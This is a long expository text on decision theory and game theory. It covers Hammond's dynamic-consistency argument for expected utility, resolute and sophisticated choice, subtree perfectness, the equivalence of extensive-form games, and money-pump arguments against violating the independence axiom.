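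Agents that ignore, predict or resist their later preferences each violate a different condition. The naive agent plans to take the wrench but then takes the sweater, so it violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the sweater and never treats taking the wrench as a plan it could carry out, so it violates coincidence. The resolute agent takes the wrench despite its later preference, so it violates separability, the condition McClennen gives up.

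Hammond objects that people who adopt alternatives to expected utility may revise their plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. This objection fits the naive agent best, because a resolute agent sticks to its plan and a sophisticated agent avoids plans it would have to revise.

Isaac Levi, another philosopher, raised two objections, one of them to the ranking itself. Hammond counts him, with Teddy Seidenfeld and Truman Bewley, among the few critics of the orthodox theory who reject even the assumption that an agent must rank its options. Levi held that an agent with poor evidence may reasonably consider a range of probabilities. It may then accept any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of them, a rule he called E-admissibility. This can leave several acceptable options that are not equally good.

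Levi also objects to treating a tree as a menu of plans. At the start of Tree E, an agent can't make its later choice between the sweater and the wrench, and can only predict it. If it is sure that it would take the sweater, it can't now choose "take the wrench after heads", any more than it can choose how the coin lands. But Tree F does offer the wrench ticket, so on Levi's view the two trees present different problems, and the agent may treat them differently.

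This objection is serious because Hammond counts a lottery as available whenever some plan leads to it, even a plan the agent would never carry out. He can reply that nothing outside the agent prevents it from taking the wrench. That reply is convincing when we judge an agent's whole course of action from outside, but it is less helpful to an agent at the start of the tree, which has to decide what to do now given how it will actually behave later.

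A critic could also object to the unrestricted domain on the grounds that nobody ever faces every logically possible tree. Hammond replies that a complete theory should handle even purely hypothetical problems. Excluding only enormous or bizarre trees wouldn't block the proof of independence anyway, because it needs nothing stranger than Trees E and F. Someone who decides today which builder to hire if a storm damages the roof, instead of waiting to see whether it does, faces the same kind of choice. The objection is stronger when an outcome makes sense in only some trees. For example, "a wrench, after turning down a ticket for a sweater" can't be an outcome in a tree where nobody offered such a ticket. The more of the path Hammond counts as part of the outcome, the harder it is to maintain that every outcome can appear in every tree.

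### How other decision rules behave in trees

Hammond starts from behaviour in trees and derives a ranking. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, start instead from a rule for choosing among gambles. A gamble lists what the agent would get in each possible state of the world. The rule can be any that accepts at least one gamble from every finite set, and it need not involve probabilities or utilities. At the start of the tree, the agent lists every plan, works out the gamble each plan leads to, and keeps the plans whose gambles the rule accepts.

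This procedure guarantees tree-shape irrelevance, because two trees with the same gambles yield the same acceptable ones. But it may violate a condition the authors call subtree perfectness, after Reinhard Selten's similar condition for games. This condition requires that, at any choice point the agent might reach by following an acceptable plan, what remains of the acceptable plans is exactly what the rule would accept if the tree began there. Given dynamic consistency, subtree perfectness is equivalent to McClennen's separability.

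Even a very cautious rule can violate subtree perfectness. Suppose an agent rejects a gamble only if another one does at least as well in every state and better in some. It can take $3 for certain, or refuse and choose between $2 for certain and a bet that pays $5 if it rains and nothing otherwise. At the start, it rejects the plan that leads to $2, because $3 is better whatever the weather. It accepts both the $3 and the bet, since each pays more in one kind of weather. But if it refuses the $3 and then considers the remaining choice afresh, it accepts the $2 as well as the bet, because the bet might pay nothing, and so it may end up with $2 after turning down $3.

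Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule is subtree perfect if and only if it satisfies three conditions. First, the rule must treat two gambles alike if they give the same results in every state that is still possible, which is a mostly technical condition. Second, it must satisfy Arrow's condition and therefore rank all gambles. Third, it must satisfy a form of independence, so that what is acceptable given some event doesn't depend on what the agent would have received if the event had not occurred. They need only two small trees to show that subtree perfectness requires all three conditions.

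Few rules apart from expected utility meet these conditions. The cautious rule in the example doesn't rank all gambles, and neither does Levi's E-admissibility. An agent that judges each gamble by its worst expected payoff over a range of probabilities does rank them all, but it makes the popular choices from Ellsberg's urn, so it violates the independence condition. The lexicographic agent meets the conditions, and so does an agent that maximises expected utility, provided no chance event in the tree has probability zero.

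For rules of this kind, subtree perfectness holds exactly when the one-shot and sequential solutions agree. The one-shot solution is a set of complete plans, while the sequential solution is what remains after crossing out the unacceptable moves at each choice point. To see how they can differ, suppose the agent chooses between the sweater and the wrench after heads, and between the snack and a book after tails. At the start it accepts the plan for the sweater or the snack and the plan for the wrench or the book, but rejects the other two. Crossing out moves can't give the same result, because removing any of the four moves would remove an accepted plan, and keeping all four would keep the two rejected plans.

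Yet a rule can lack subtree perfectness and still let the agent find its acceptable plans by working backward. In the example with the $3, the agent starts at the second choice point and keeps both the $2 and the bet. It then compares these with the $3 and discards the $2, which leaves the same plans it accepted when it considered everything at once.

*Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) reports a similarly mild inconsistency for E-admissibility and for maximality, a rule that rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the range. Under both rules, a move that is unacceptable in the whole tree may look acceptable later, but an acceptable move never becomes unacceptable. An agent that follows Levi's rule therefore has to remember what it ruled out at the start, and if it does, it will not take the $2. This departs from Hammond's premises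 much less than the failure of subtree perfectness might suggest, but it still conflicts with separability, under which options that are no longer available shouldn't matter.

### Regret, and trees that grow

In 2022 Hammond rebuilt his argument around regret. He uses an example from Savage, in which a man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and could have it with a radio installed for a total of $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling to him. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it. He is therefore tempted to buy the radio together with the car, but not to add it later.

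Hammond calls an outcome predictably regrettable if it results from a mistake that the agent could have recognised in advance. Losing a sensible bet doesn't count, and neither does the feeling of regret, which he would include in the outcome. He begins with the agent's preferences between pairs of options, given each possible event. These preferences are "prerational" if some way of behaving in all finite trees agrees with them and can be understood as avoiding predictably regrettable outcomes. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. If they also satisfy continuity and a generalised form of state independence, the agent maximises expected utility and gives every possible state a probability above zero.

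Hammond derives more from the appeal to regret than it supports, though it is easier to accept than an abstract demand that the shape of a tree should not matter. In his formal definition, the outcomes an agent may reach in a tree must be exactly those it wouldn't regret choosing from the full set. But to avoid regret, an agent only has to avoid the outcomes it would regret. This weaker requirement is Ahmed's half of the principle, C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*), and it doesn't yield a ranking. For example, the search committee that always eliminates candidate c first never makes an appointment it regrets, but it fails Hammond's definition.

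The 2022 paper also treats plans differently. Hammond lets the agent make a new plan at every choice point, and counts only the move it makes there. Dynamic consistency then holds by construction, because there is no earlier plan for the agent's behaviour to contradict. This makes the theory simpler, but it gives a resolute agent no reason to change, since such an agent holds that an earlier plan should count.

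Both versions of the argument assume that the agent has the complete tree. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) drops this assumption. Most real trees are far too large to analyse, so the agent cuts off some branches. At each cut, it estimates the expected utility it would have found by working through everything beyond that point. It then works backward as usual. Because Hammond treats these estimates much like ordinary outcomes, his earlier results carry over to the truncated tree. Chess programs do something similar when they estimate the value of a position by playing out many partly random games from it.

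A tree may also grow in ways the agent didn't foresee, which Hammond calls enlivening. A new set of choices may appear where the agent thought a branch ended, or an unexpected event may interrupt a branch halfway. Hammond reads the story of Ulysses this way. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a quick route past an island and a slow detour, and their tree didn't include the Sirens. The sorceress Circe enlarges Ulysses's tree with each piece of advice, first by warning him about the singing, then by suggesting that he stop the crew's ears with wax, and finally by adding the option of tying him to the mast.

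Hammond recommends that after every decision the agent discard the branches it can no longer reach, use the effort saved to examine the rest in more detail, and then choose again. To warn against skipping this step, he cites a game that Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, lost to the program Deep Fritz in 2006. Kramnik settled on a queen move at least five moves in advance and rechecked his calculations repeatedly, but when he played it, he overlooked that his opponent could checkmate him on the next move.

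When a tree grows, the agent also has to revise its probabilities. A rule called reverse Bayesianism requires the new probabilities, conditional on nothing unexpected happening, to match the old ones. If an agent gave heads and tails 50% each and now sees a 10% chance that the coin will roll under the sofa, it should give them 45% each. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have described exceptions to this rule, and Hammond takes these exceptions as a sign of what his kind of tree leaves out.

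The theory puts few limits on the estimates at the cuts. Hammond acknowledges that full rationality would require some justification for them, as it would for the agent's utilities and probabilities, but he doesn't try to provide one. The order of offers can therefore still matter. Two people with the same preferences may receive the same offers in different orders, cut their trees in different places and end up with different presents, even if each chose perfectly well within the tree they had drawn.

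## Proofs for games: when other players respond to the order of moves

Unlike the chance of rain, another person's behavior may well change when the host takes the wrench off the list of presents, or when that person sees what the agent has turned down. The order of moves can then affect what the agent gets by changing what the other person expects it to do.

In 1996, Hammond proposed extending tree-shape irrelevance to games, so that if two games give the players equivalent plans with the same results, the same outcomes should be acceptable in both. His earlier proofs don't carry over directly, because they compare what one agent does with different menus while everything else stays fixed. As Marco Mariotti and Pierpaolo Battigalli pointed out, changing one player's options in a game usually gives the other players a reason to change their plans.

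Battigalli also suggested a remedy, which Hammond adopted. It adds an exact copy of the player, who bets on what the others will do but can't affect what any of them gets. The others have no reason to respond to the copy's options, so Hammond can vary those options freely and apply his single-agent theorem. The copy must therefore maximise expected utility, using some set of probabilities for the others' plans, and so must the original player. But this puts few limits on what those probabilities should be, and the order of moves may affect them.

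### One table, two trees

Game theorists describe a game in two ways. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves at each point and which points the mover can't tell apart. The strategic form, or normal form, is for two players a table with a row for each of one player's plans, a column for each of the other's, and both players' payoffs in every cell. The reduced strategic form merges any plans that give everyone the same payoffs whatever the other players do.

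Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give an example of two trees with the same reduced table. We'll call the players Ann and Bob. In the one-step tree, Ann chooses Top, Middle or Bottom. Top ends the game. Otherwise Bob chooses Left or Right, knowing only that Ann didn't choose Top. In the two-step tree, Ann first decides whether to choose Top. If she doesn't, she chooses between Middle and Bottom, and Bob chooses Left or Right, again knowing only that she didn't choose Top.

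| Ann's plan | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Ann 3, Bob 5 | Ann 3, Bob 5 |
| Middle | Ann 2, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 1 |
| Bottom | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 2, Bob 0 |

In the two-step tree, Ann has four plans, as the agent does in Tree B. Two of them lead to Top whatever Bob does, so they merge into one row.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own plan. Top and Left form one because Ann gets less from Middle or Bottom when Bob chooses Left, and Bob gets 5 from either Left or Right when Ann chooses Top. Middle and Right form another.

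David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) is stricter. Players must have beliefs about where they are in the game at every point where they might have to move, even points they don't expect to reach, and every planned move must be best given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be the limit of what players would believe if everyone made occasional mistakes, as those mistakes became ever rarer.

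In the one-step tree, Top and Left pass this test. If Ann plans to take Top, then Middle and Bottom are both mistakes, and the definition doesn't make either one more likely. So Bob may believe that a mistake would probably be Bottom, in which case Left is his best reply.

In the two-step tree, they fail. Once Ann has passed up Top, she has a separate choice between Middle and Bottom, and Middle gives her more whatever Bob does. So Bob must expect Middle and choose Right. Ann foresees this and passes up Top to get 4. Splitting her choice into two steps eliminates the equilibrium that Bob likes best.

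### What Bob can infer from Ann's first step

Bob could reach the same conclusion in the one-step tree if he thought about what Ann gave up. Top would have given her 3 for certain, and Bottom can't give her more than 2. If she is rational and didn't choose Top, she must have chosen Middle. Game theorists call this forward induction, because Bob uses a past move to work out what Ann is doing. In backward induction, he would consider only what it would be rational to do from that point on.

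Forward induction can settle a game even when splitting moves doesn't help. Hillas and Kohlberg give another example, from Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in which Ann can stop and receive 2, or continue to a game in which she and Bob must coordinate. One way of coordinating pays her 4 and Bob 1, the other pays her 1 and Bob 4, and failing to coordinate pays nothing. Backward induction allows Ann to stop, because she may expect Bob to insist on the outcome he prefers. But if she continues, Bob should infer that she is aiming for 4, since she could have had 2 by stopping, and go along with her.

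A critic can reply that an unexpected move might show that Ann isn't rational. Philip Reny, and separately Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine, showed that if Bob may draw that conclusion, hardly any equilibria are excluded. In the game with the table above, Top and Left survive in both trees, since Bob may think that if Ann was foolish enough to pass up Top, she could also choose Bottom.

So the two trees give the same result if Bob always assumes Ann has good reasons for her moves, and also if he may stop assuming this after a surprise. Sequential equilibrium treats the trees differently because it requires Bob to assume that Ann's later choices are sensible but lets him believe almost anything about a single unexpected move. The example is therefore better evidence that sequential equilibrium has a gap than that the number of steps matters.

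### Transformations that leave the table unchanged

Frederick Thompson's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952) describes four changes to a tree that are enough to turn any finite game into any other with the same reduced table:

- Interchange: if two players move without seeing each other's choices, either may come first in the tree.
- Coalescing: if a player makes two moves in a row and learns nothing in between, the two may become one, or one may become two.
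- Superfluous moves: a player may gain a choice at a point where nothing they do affects the result.
- Inflation and deflation: a player may gain or lose information about their own earlier moves, where their plan already settles what those moves were.

Ann's two trees differ only by coalescing. Kohlberg and Mertens later added two transformations for chance events and argued that none of the transformations affects anything strategically important.

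Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, reject the fourth transformation, deflation. It can turn a player who remembers their own moves into one who has forgotten them, which seems a real change in the player's situation. They show that interchange, coalescing and a modified superfluous-move transformation are enough to reduce any finite tree to its reduced table, provided players remember everything they knew and did.

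### Should predictions survive these transformations?

Hillas and Kohlberg think these transformations should make no difference, at least to which patterns of play are self-enforcing. A pattern is self-enforcing if no rational player who expects it has a reason to depart from it. If Ann had to hand in a complete plan before the game, she could already consider everything that might influence her during it, and her incentives would be the same. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, likewise describe the transformations as different framings of one problem, and consider it undesirable for a theory of rational play to depend on them.

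Reinhard Selten, who introduced backward induction into the study of equilibrium, held that reducing a tree to a table loses information. Suppose Ann can stop and receive 5, or continue to a second game with Bob in which every equilibrium gives her at least 6. In the tree, she should continue. But the table has a Nash equilibrium in which she stops, because she expects Bob to randomise between two moves so that she would get at most 4 by continuing.

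Eric van Damme's 1984 theorem weakens this objection. He proved that a proper equilibrium of a table yields a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that table. Proper equilibrium is a test Roger Myerson designed for tables, in which players make worse mistakes far less often than milder ones. It rules out stopping in Selten's kind of example. In the game with Middle and Bottom, Bottom is always the worse mistake, so Bob expects Middle, and only Middle and Right remain. In both cases the table contained enough information, but Nash equilibrium didn't use it.

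In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (1993), Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson go further and look for the parts of a game tree in the payoff table itself. Bob's two columns give the same payoffs when Ann chooses Top, so his choice matters only if she chooses Middle or Bottom. Those two rows therefore work like a smaller game inside the larger one, whether or not the tree gives Ann a separate move to choose between them.

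There is a harder problem for anyone who wants both backward induction and independence from the tree. Suppose Ann can stop, in which case she wins 1 from Bob, or continue to a matching game in which she wins 2 if their choices match and loses 2 if they don't. Now give her one more option after she continues: a chance device that gives her the result of stopping with probability α and otherwise makes one of her two ordinary moves for her. Ann could already produce this mixture by randomising, so the device adds nothing new to the table. Yet in the only sequential equilibrium, Ann stops and Bob's plan is to choose Left with probability

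(4 − 3α) / (8 − 4α).

This is 1/2 if α is 0, and 5/12 if α is 1/2. So a theory that must name one exact plan for Bob either violates backward induction or lets a redundant option change its answer.

Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that a solution should be a set of equilibria. Ann stops for every value of α, and she is content to do so as long as she believes that the probability of Left is between 1/4 and 3/4. A set is a convincing solution here because Bob never has to carry out his plan. Hillas and Kohlberg admit that they do not fully understand such sets, and that the idea runs into real difficulties with more than two players, since a third player's best choice may depend on details that the set leaves open.

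Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger raise a different objection, using a tree without payoffs. Player 1 can stop or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop or continue, and if both continue, player 1 chooses between two endings, so there are four possible outcomes. Merging the two plans in which player 1 stops immediately leaves a table with three rows and two columns. They show that no tree has exactly this table as its unreduced strategic form. With so few plans, each player could have only one decision to make. If player 1 moved first, two of the three rows would have to give a fixed outcome, but only one does. If player 2 moved first, one column would have to give a fixed outcome, but neither does.

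The reduced table may therefore not be enough to reconstruct the game it came from, which matters to someone who has found an equilibrium in the table and wants to know what would happen in the game. But Hillas and Kohlberg need only the weaker claim that the table determines which plans are rational, and that could be true even if the table doesn't determine the game tree.

### Which parts of a tree matter for behaviour

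Very different games can also have the same payoff table. For example, in one game Bob sees Ann's move and then responds. In another, he picks a rule for responding at the same moment as Ann moves, so he learns nothing about her move before he acts.

Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, therefore use a narrower notion of equivalence that ignores payoffs. They merge two of a player's plans only if both lead to the same path through the tree whatever the other players do. Two trees are equivalent if, apart from labels, they have the same merged plans and every combination of those plans leads to the same path in both. For finite trees without chance events, in which players remember what they knew and did, they prove that two trees are equivalent exactly when interchange and coalescing can turn one into the other. Interchange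 here includes making hidden moves truly simultaneous.

On this account, what a player can learn about the others before moving matters, but the number of steps in which the player makes a choice doesn't, so Ann's two trees still count as equivalent. Several theories of rational play give the same result for equivalent trees, including versions of extensive-form rationalizability, in which players keep interpreting each other's moves as rational for as long as they can. In Ann's game, this reasoning leads to Middle and Right in both trees.

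Real players may not treat equivalent trees alike. Battigalli and colleagues note that when two players make hidden moves one after the other, only the first mover can worry about being spied on. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, points out that splitting a move can change the predictions of the cognitive-hierarchy model, in which people reason to different depths and the least sophisticated choose at random. If these least sophisticated players choose at random among complete plans, they take Top a third of the time in the one-step tree but half the time in the two-step tree, where two of the four plans include it. Hillas and Kohlberg could accept this, since they don't claim that actual play is independent of the tree. Whether it is independent is a question for experiments.

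### Does caring only about outcomes give a player a utility function?

Game theorists usually write a utility at the end of every branch and assume that each player maximises its expected value. In *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games*, Andrés Perea asks whether this assumes more than that players care only about outcomes. He separates two conditions:

- Preference-based consequentialism: given what a player believes about the others, the ranking of any two plans depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes each would lead to.
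- Utility-based consequentialism: a single utility function on outcomes represents all these rankings through expected utility.

The utility-based condition always implies the preference-based one. To see what both exclude, suppose you are arguing with your friend Barbara and decide to leave the room. You slam the door if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, and otherwise you leave quietly. If an outcome includes only what people actually do, you violate both conditions. You also violate Hammond's separability, because what Barbara would have done isn't part of the remaining tree. If the outcome includes what she would have done, you can satisfy both conditions.

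Perea's counterexample to the reverse implication has three players. Player 1 chooses a or b. After a, player 1 chooses c or d while player 2 chooses e or f. The game ends if they choose c and e, or d and f. In every other case, including after b, player 3 chooses g or h without knowing which choices came before. The table shows the outcome of each combination, with player 1's utility in brackets.

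| Player 1's plan | e and g | f and g | e and h | f and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | z1 (−1) | z3 (0) | z1 (1) | z4 (0) |
| a, then d | z5 (0) | z2 (0) | z6 (0) | z2 (0) |
| b | z7 (0) | z7 (0) | z8 (0) | z8 (0) |

Outcome z1 has two different utilities. That alone doesn't violate the utility-based condition, because adding the same number to a whole column never changes player 1's choices, and this sometimes removes such a discrepancy. Here it can't. A single utility function would require

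(z7 − z2) + (z2 − z8) = (z7 − z1) + (z1 − z8),

where each difference stands for how strongly player 1 prefers one outcome to the other. Both sides should equal z7 − z8, but comparing utilities within columns gives 0 on the left and 2 on the right. Player 1 seems indifferent between z7 and z2 and between z2 and z8, yet seems to prefer z7 to z1 and z1 to z8.

These preferences still satisfy the preference-based condition. For the plans "a, then c" and b, the probabilities of z3 and z4 under the first plan, together with those of z7 and z8 under b, determine how likely player 1 thinks each column is. The same holds for every other pair of plans. Two different beliefs therefore never give the same outcome probabilities for both plans in a pair, so the condition never requires two rankings to match.

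Perea concludes that writing utilities in the tree, as is usual, can require assumptions beyond consequentialism. One could also conclude that his preference-based condition is too weak in this game, since player 1 satisfies it only because there is nothing to compare. Hammond's theorem yields a utility function because it covers the agent's choices in every finite tree, including a direct choice between z7 and z1, whereas Perea considers a single game.

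The two conditions are equivalent in many simpler games. Perea proves this for games in which the player has only two plans, everyone sees all past moves, or there are only two players and both remember what they knew and did. The proof assumes that expected utility represents the player's preferences over plans, and that no plan is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some.

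## Avoidable loss: agents who violate independence

An agent that violates independence must break one of Hammond's premises, but it may not mind that. It is more likely to mind losing money, so some defenders of the axiom look for a decision tree in which such an agent pays for something it could have had for free.

### One agent and two pairs of lotteries

Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The figures come from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Each preference makes sense by itself. In the first choice, an agent that gambles may get nothing when it could have had $3,000. In the second, it will probably get nothing whichever option it picks, so it might as well try for the larger prize.

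No utilities fit both preferences. If $4,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires $3,000 to have a utility above 0.8. The second requires a quarter of that utility to be below 0.2, so the utility itself must be below 0.8. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so the agent violates independence by reversing its preference.

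The agent may still follow a precise rule. In philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent can give a probability more or less weight than its actual size. Suppose our agent values money in proportion to the amount, but treats an 80% chance of a gain as if it were 70%, a 25% chance as if it were 20%, and a 20% chance as if it were 17%. Then the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,800 to it, less than the certain $3,000. But the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $680, more than the 25% chance of $3,000, which is worth $600.

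### The agent in a tree

Tree G starts with a draw that the agent has a 25% chance of winning. If it loses, it gets nothing. If it wins, it chooses between $3,000 and a gamble with an 80% chance of paying $4,000. In Tree H, the agent chooses a ticket before the draw. If the agent wins, the safe ticket pays $3,000 and the risky ticket gives it the gamble. Before the draw, both trees offer a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In Tree H, the agent takes the risky ticket.

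In Tree G, the naive version of the agent plans to gamble if it wins the draw. But once it has won, it prefers the $3,000 and takes it, so it ends up with the lottery it ranked lower. A dealer can also make the agent lose money whatever happens. He gives it the safe ticket, and it pays him $10 to exchange this for the risky one. If it wins the draw, it pays him another $10 to turn the gamble back into $3,000. It then has $2,980, when it could have had $3,000 by keeping the safe ticket. If it loses the draw, it is $10 down.

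The sophisticated version refuses the first exchange because it knows it would only switch back. But it also knows that it would take the $3,000 after winning the draw, so Tree G is worth only $600 to it. Suppose a notary offers, before the draw, to bind it to the gamble for $10. The agent accepts, because the risky lottery less $10 is worth $670 to it, and it would pay any fee below $80.

Yet the agent could have followed the same plan for free, by refusing the notary's offer and gambling if it won the draw.

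| Course of action | Loses the draw (75%) | Wins the draw, but the gamble fails (5%) | Wins the draw, and the gamble succeeds (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the notary | −$10 | −$10 | $3,990 |
| Refuses, then gambles | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Refuses, then takes the $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Paying the notary leaves the agent $10 worse off in every case than gambling without him. Hammond objected only that such an agent ends up with a lottery it would have rejected at the start. Katie Steele has pointed out that it is a more serious objection that the agent loses in every case.

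The resolute version refuses to pay and gambles if it wins the draw, so it gets its 20% chance of $4,000 for free. It does this even though it would take the $3,000 if someone offered it the same choice on its own.

The sophisticated agent takes the risky lottery in Tree H but ends up with the safe one in Tree G, so it gives up tree-shape irrelevance, though it keeps separability. The resolute agent takes the risky lottery in both trees, so it keeps tree-shape irrelevance and gives up separability. Hammond's proof supports expected utility only for an agent that keeps both conditions.

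*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) derives the same loss without a notary. The agent already owns the risky ticket, and a dealer announces that if the agent wins the draw, he will offer it $3,000 in place of the gamble. The agent knows it would accept, which would turn its ticket into a 25% chance of $3,000. It prefers its current ticket, so it pays the dealer not to make the offer, although it could have refused the offer when it came.

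The agent would also pay to choose before learning whether it had won the draw. In 1988 the economist Peter Wakker used cases like this to argue that people who violate independence may turn down free information.

### From one reversal to the whole axiom

The dealer can exploit our agent because its preference reverses. The full axiom also excludes an agent that prefers $3,000 to the gamble but is indifferent between the two tickets. For this case, Gustafsson lowers the safe prize to $2,999. The agent presumably still prefers the safe prize to the gamble. But a 25% chance of $2,999 is worse than a 25% chance of $3,000, and therefore worse than the risky ticket. The preference now reverses, and the dealer can proceed as before. This step requires the agent to have complete and transitive preferences, which the simpler argument did not.

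Maurice Allais's 1953 example needs a separate argument. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. We can't tell from these preferences how such a person would choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, so there may be no simple reversal to exploit.

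Gustafsson has the dealer toss a fair coin. On heads, the agent holds the 11% chance of $1 million. On tails, it holds the lottery that might pay nothing. Either way, the dealer then offers to swap this for the option the agent prefers, for a $2 fee, and the agent would accept. But before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not it would make these swaps. An agent that foresees paying $2 for the same overall chances will pay $1 in advance to prevent the offers. It could have kept that dollar by refusing both swaps.

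Someone who finds Allais's preferences reasonable can't easily object that this argument ignores attitudes to risk. Its only assumption is that an agent would rather not pay extra for the same chances of the same prizes. Buchak, who defends these preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

### Does a risk still count after it has passed?

Mark Machina (1989) and Edward McClennen (1990) both respond to such cases by giving up separability, but for different reasons.

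Machina thinks that an agent who violates independence still cares about the risks it has already run. In a passage quoted in Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), he describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not as irrelevant. When our agent wins the draw, it has survived a 75% risk of getting nothing. On Machina's view, it may treat the gamble as the last stage of a 20% chance of $4,000, and so prefer it to the $3,000. It then needs no willpower to carry out its plan.

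Gustafsson sees this as a mistake about sunk costs. A lost opportunity can't come back, so he sees no reason for the agent to care about it for its own sake. Machina's best-known case, in which a mother decides which of two children gets a treat, also involves fairness, but nobody in Tree G has a claim to fair treatment. If two people face the same choice between $3,000 and the gamble, it is hard to see why one should gamble just because he might have lost an earlier draw. But this objection assumes that earlier risks don't matter, which Machina denies.

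McClennen's resolute agent relies on its plan instead. If it still prefers the $3,000 after winning the draw and gambles anyway, it acts against its own preference at that moment. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because the preference is supposed to take account of everything the agent cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that following the plan can still serve the agent's ends, because the plan gives it something better than it would have had without one. Our agent, for instance, prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000 it would otherwise have had. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that after the draw the alternative to gambling is $3,000 in cash rather than a 25% chance of it.

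If adopting the plan changes what the agent wants, so that it actually prefers the gamble when the time comes, then it has avoided the loss by dropping one of the preferences that made it exploitable. Gustafsson says that such an agent defeats the money pump but concedes the argument. He adds that changing one's preferences is a further option, which Tree G doesn't contain. If the agent did have this option, the dealer could charge for it.

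People who make plans can still break them, so it is no better to say that adopting a plan binds an agent without any outside enforcement. Adding a separate, higher-level desire to be steadfast doesn't help much either, because if the agent cares about steadfastness, this should already affect how it ranks its options.

These replies work well against an agent that has considered everything it cares about and concluded that the $3,000 is better, but they are weaker if the agent didn't form its preference between lotteries that way.

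### Finding a resolute plan

Resolute agents also have a practical problem, because they can't work backward. Working backward would eliminate the gamble at the second choice in Tree G before the agent had compared the risky lottery with the safe one. The agent has to compare whole plans instead, and their number grows very quickly. Suppose that in each round it chooses between two moves and then a coin lands heads or tails. If plans leave out choices that the agent's own earlier moves rule out, it has 8 plans for two rounds, 128 for three and more than two billion for five.

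Jean-Yves Jaffray, partly with Thomas Nielsen, tried to make resolute choice computable. His approach still works backward, but it keeps several good continuations at each choice point, not just the one that looks best from there. The agent then makes its final selection at the start of the tree. In Tree G it would keep both the $3,000 and the gamble, then choose the gamble. In a large tree the agent may miss the best plan because it has discarded some continuations, but it is less likely to commit to something that looks terrible when it gets there.

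### Thoma's dilemma

Teddy Seidenfeld defends the sophisticated agent with a point like Levi's. The agent knew it wouldn't gamble after winning the draw, so paying the notary was the only way to get the risky lottery, and $10 was a fair price.

Thoma doesn't find this satisfying. Nothing stops the agent from gambling except its own policy of always choosing the lottery it prefers at the time, and that policy needs a defence too. Whether it has one depends on whether the agent ultimately wants certain lotteries for their own sake or cares only about the outcomes they may lead to.

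Suppose first that the agent values lotteries in their own right. After winning the draw, it may aim for the best lottery still open to it, which is the certain $3,000. It is then pursuing its current ends well, and it doesn't matter that it had different ends before the draw. Or it may keep aiming for the best lottery it had at the start, in which case it should gamble, and there is nothing wrong with that either. If it has both aims, it should find a compromise between them, but it need not change its preferences to remove the conflict. So Hammond's two conditions look reasonable only if we switch between two accounts of what the agent wants.

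Valuing lotteries in their own right also undermines the argument from loss. Someone who loves certainty may prefer a small guaranteed sum to a lottery that pays more in every case. Or suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. They may refuse free extra candy that only the friend on the left could win, because it would make the friends' prospects unequal. If such attitudes are beyond criticism, an agent that ends up with less money in every case may not have made a mistake.

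Suppose the agent cares only about outcomes, which here means money. Paying the notary is then clearly a mistake. But such an agent has no obligation to follow its own ranking of lotteries. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and can give up 40 of them for a coin toss that might win it 100. Either choice seems reasonable, because neither clearly serves that desire better, though giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would not seem reasonable. Similarly, neither $3,000 nor an 80% chance of $4,000 is clearly the better way to get money. After the draw, the agent may therefore gamble against its preference without being irrational.

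It could also take the $3,000 after winning and refuse to pay the notary, although this goes against its initial preference. In both cases it avoids the loss and keeps its preferences. Thoma concludes that preferences that satisfy independence are one good way to avoid such losses, but not the only one.

This defence doesn't cover Ulysses, whose desires about outcomes change when he hears the song. Our agent always wants more money, and only its ranking of the ways to get it changes over time.

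Gustafsson would reject the second half of the dilemma. On his account, an agent's preferences between lotteries already express everything it cares about, so an agent that gambles while preferring the $3,000 takes what it considers worse. Thoma's account explains why the agent may do this, but makes it less clear why the agent should rank lotteries at all if it can ignore the ranking whenever doing so is useful.

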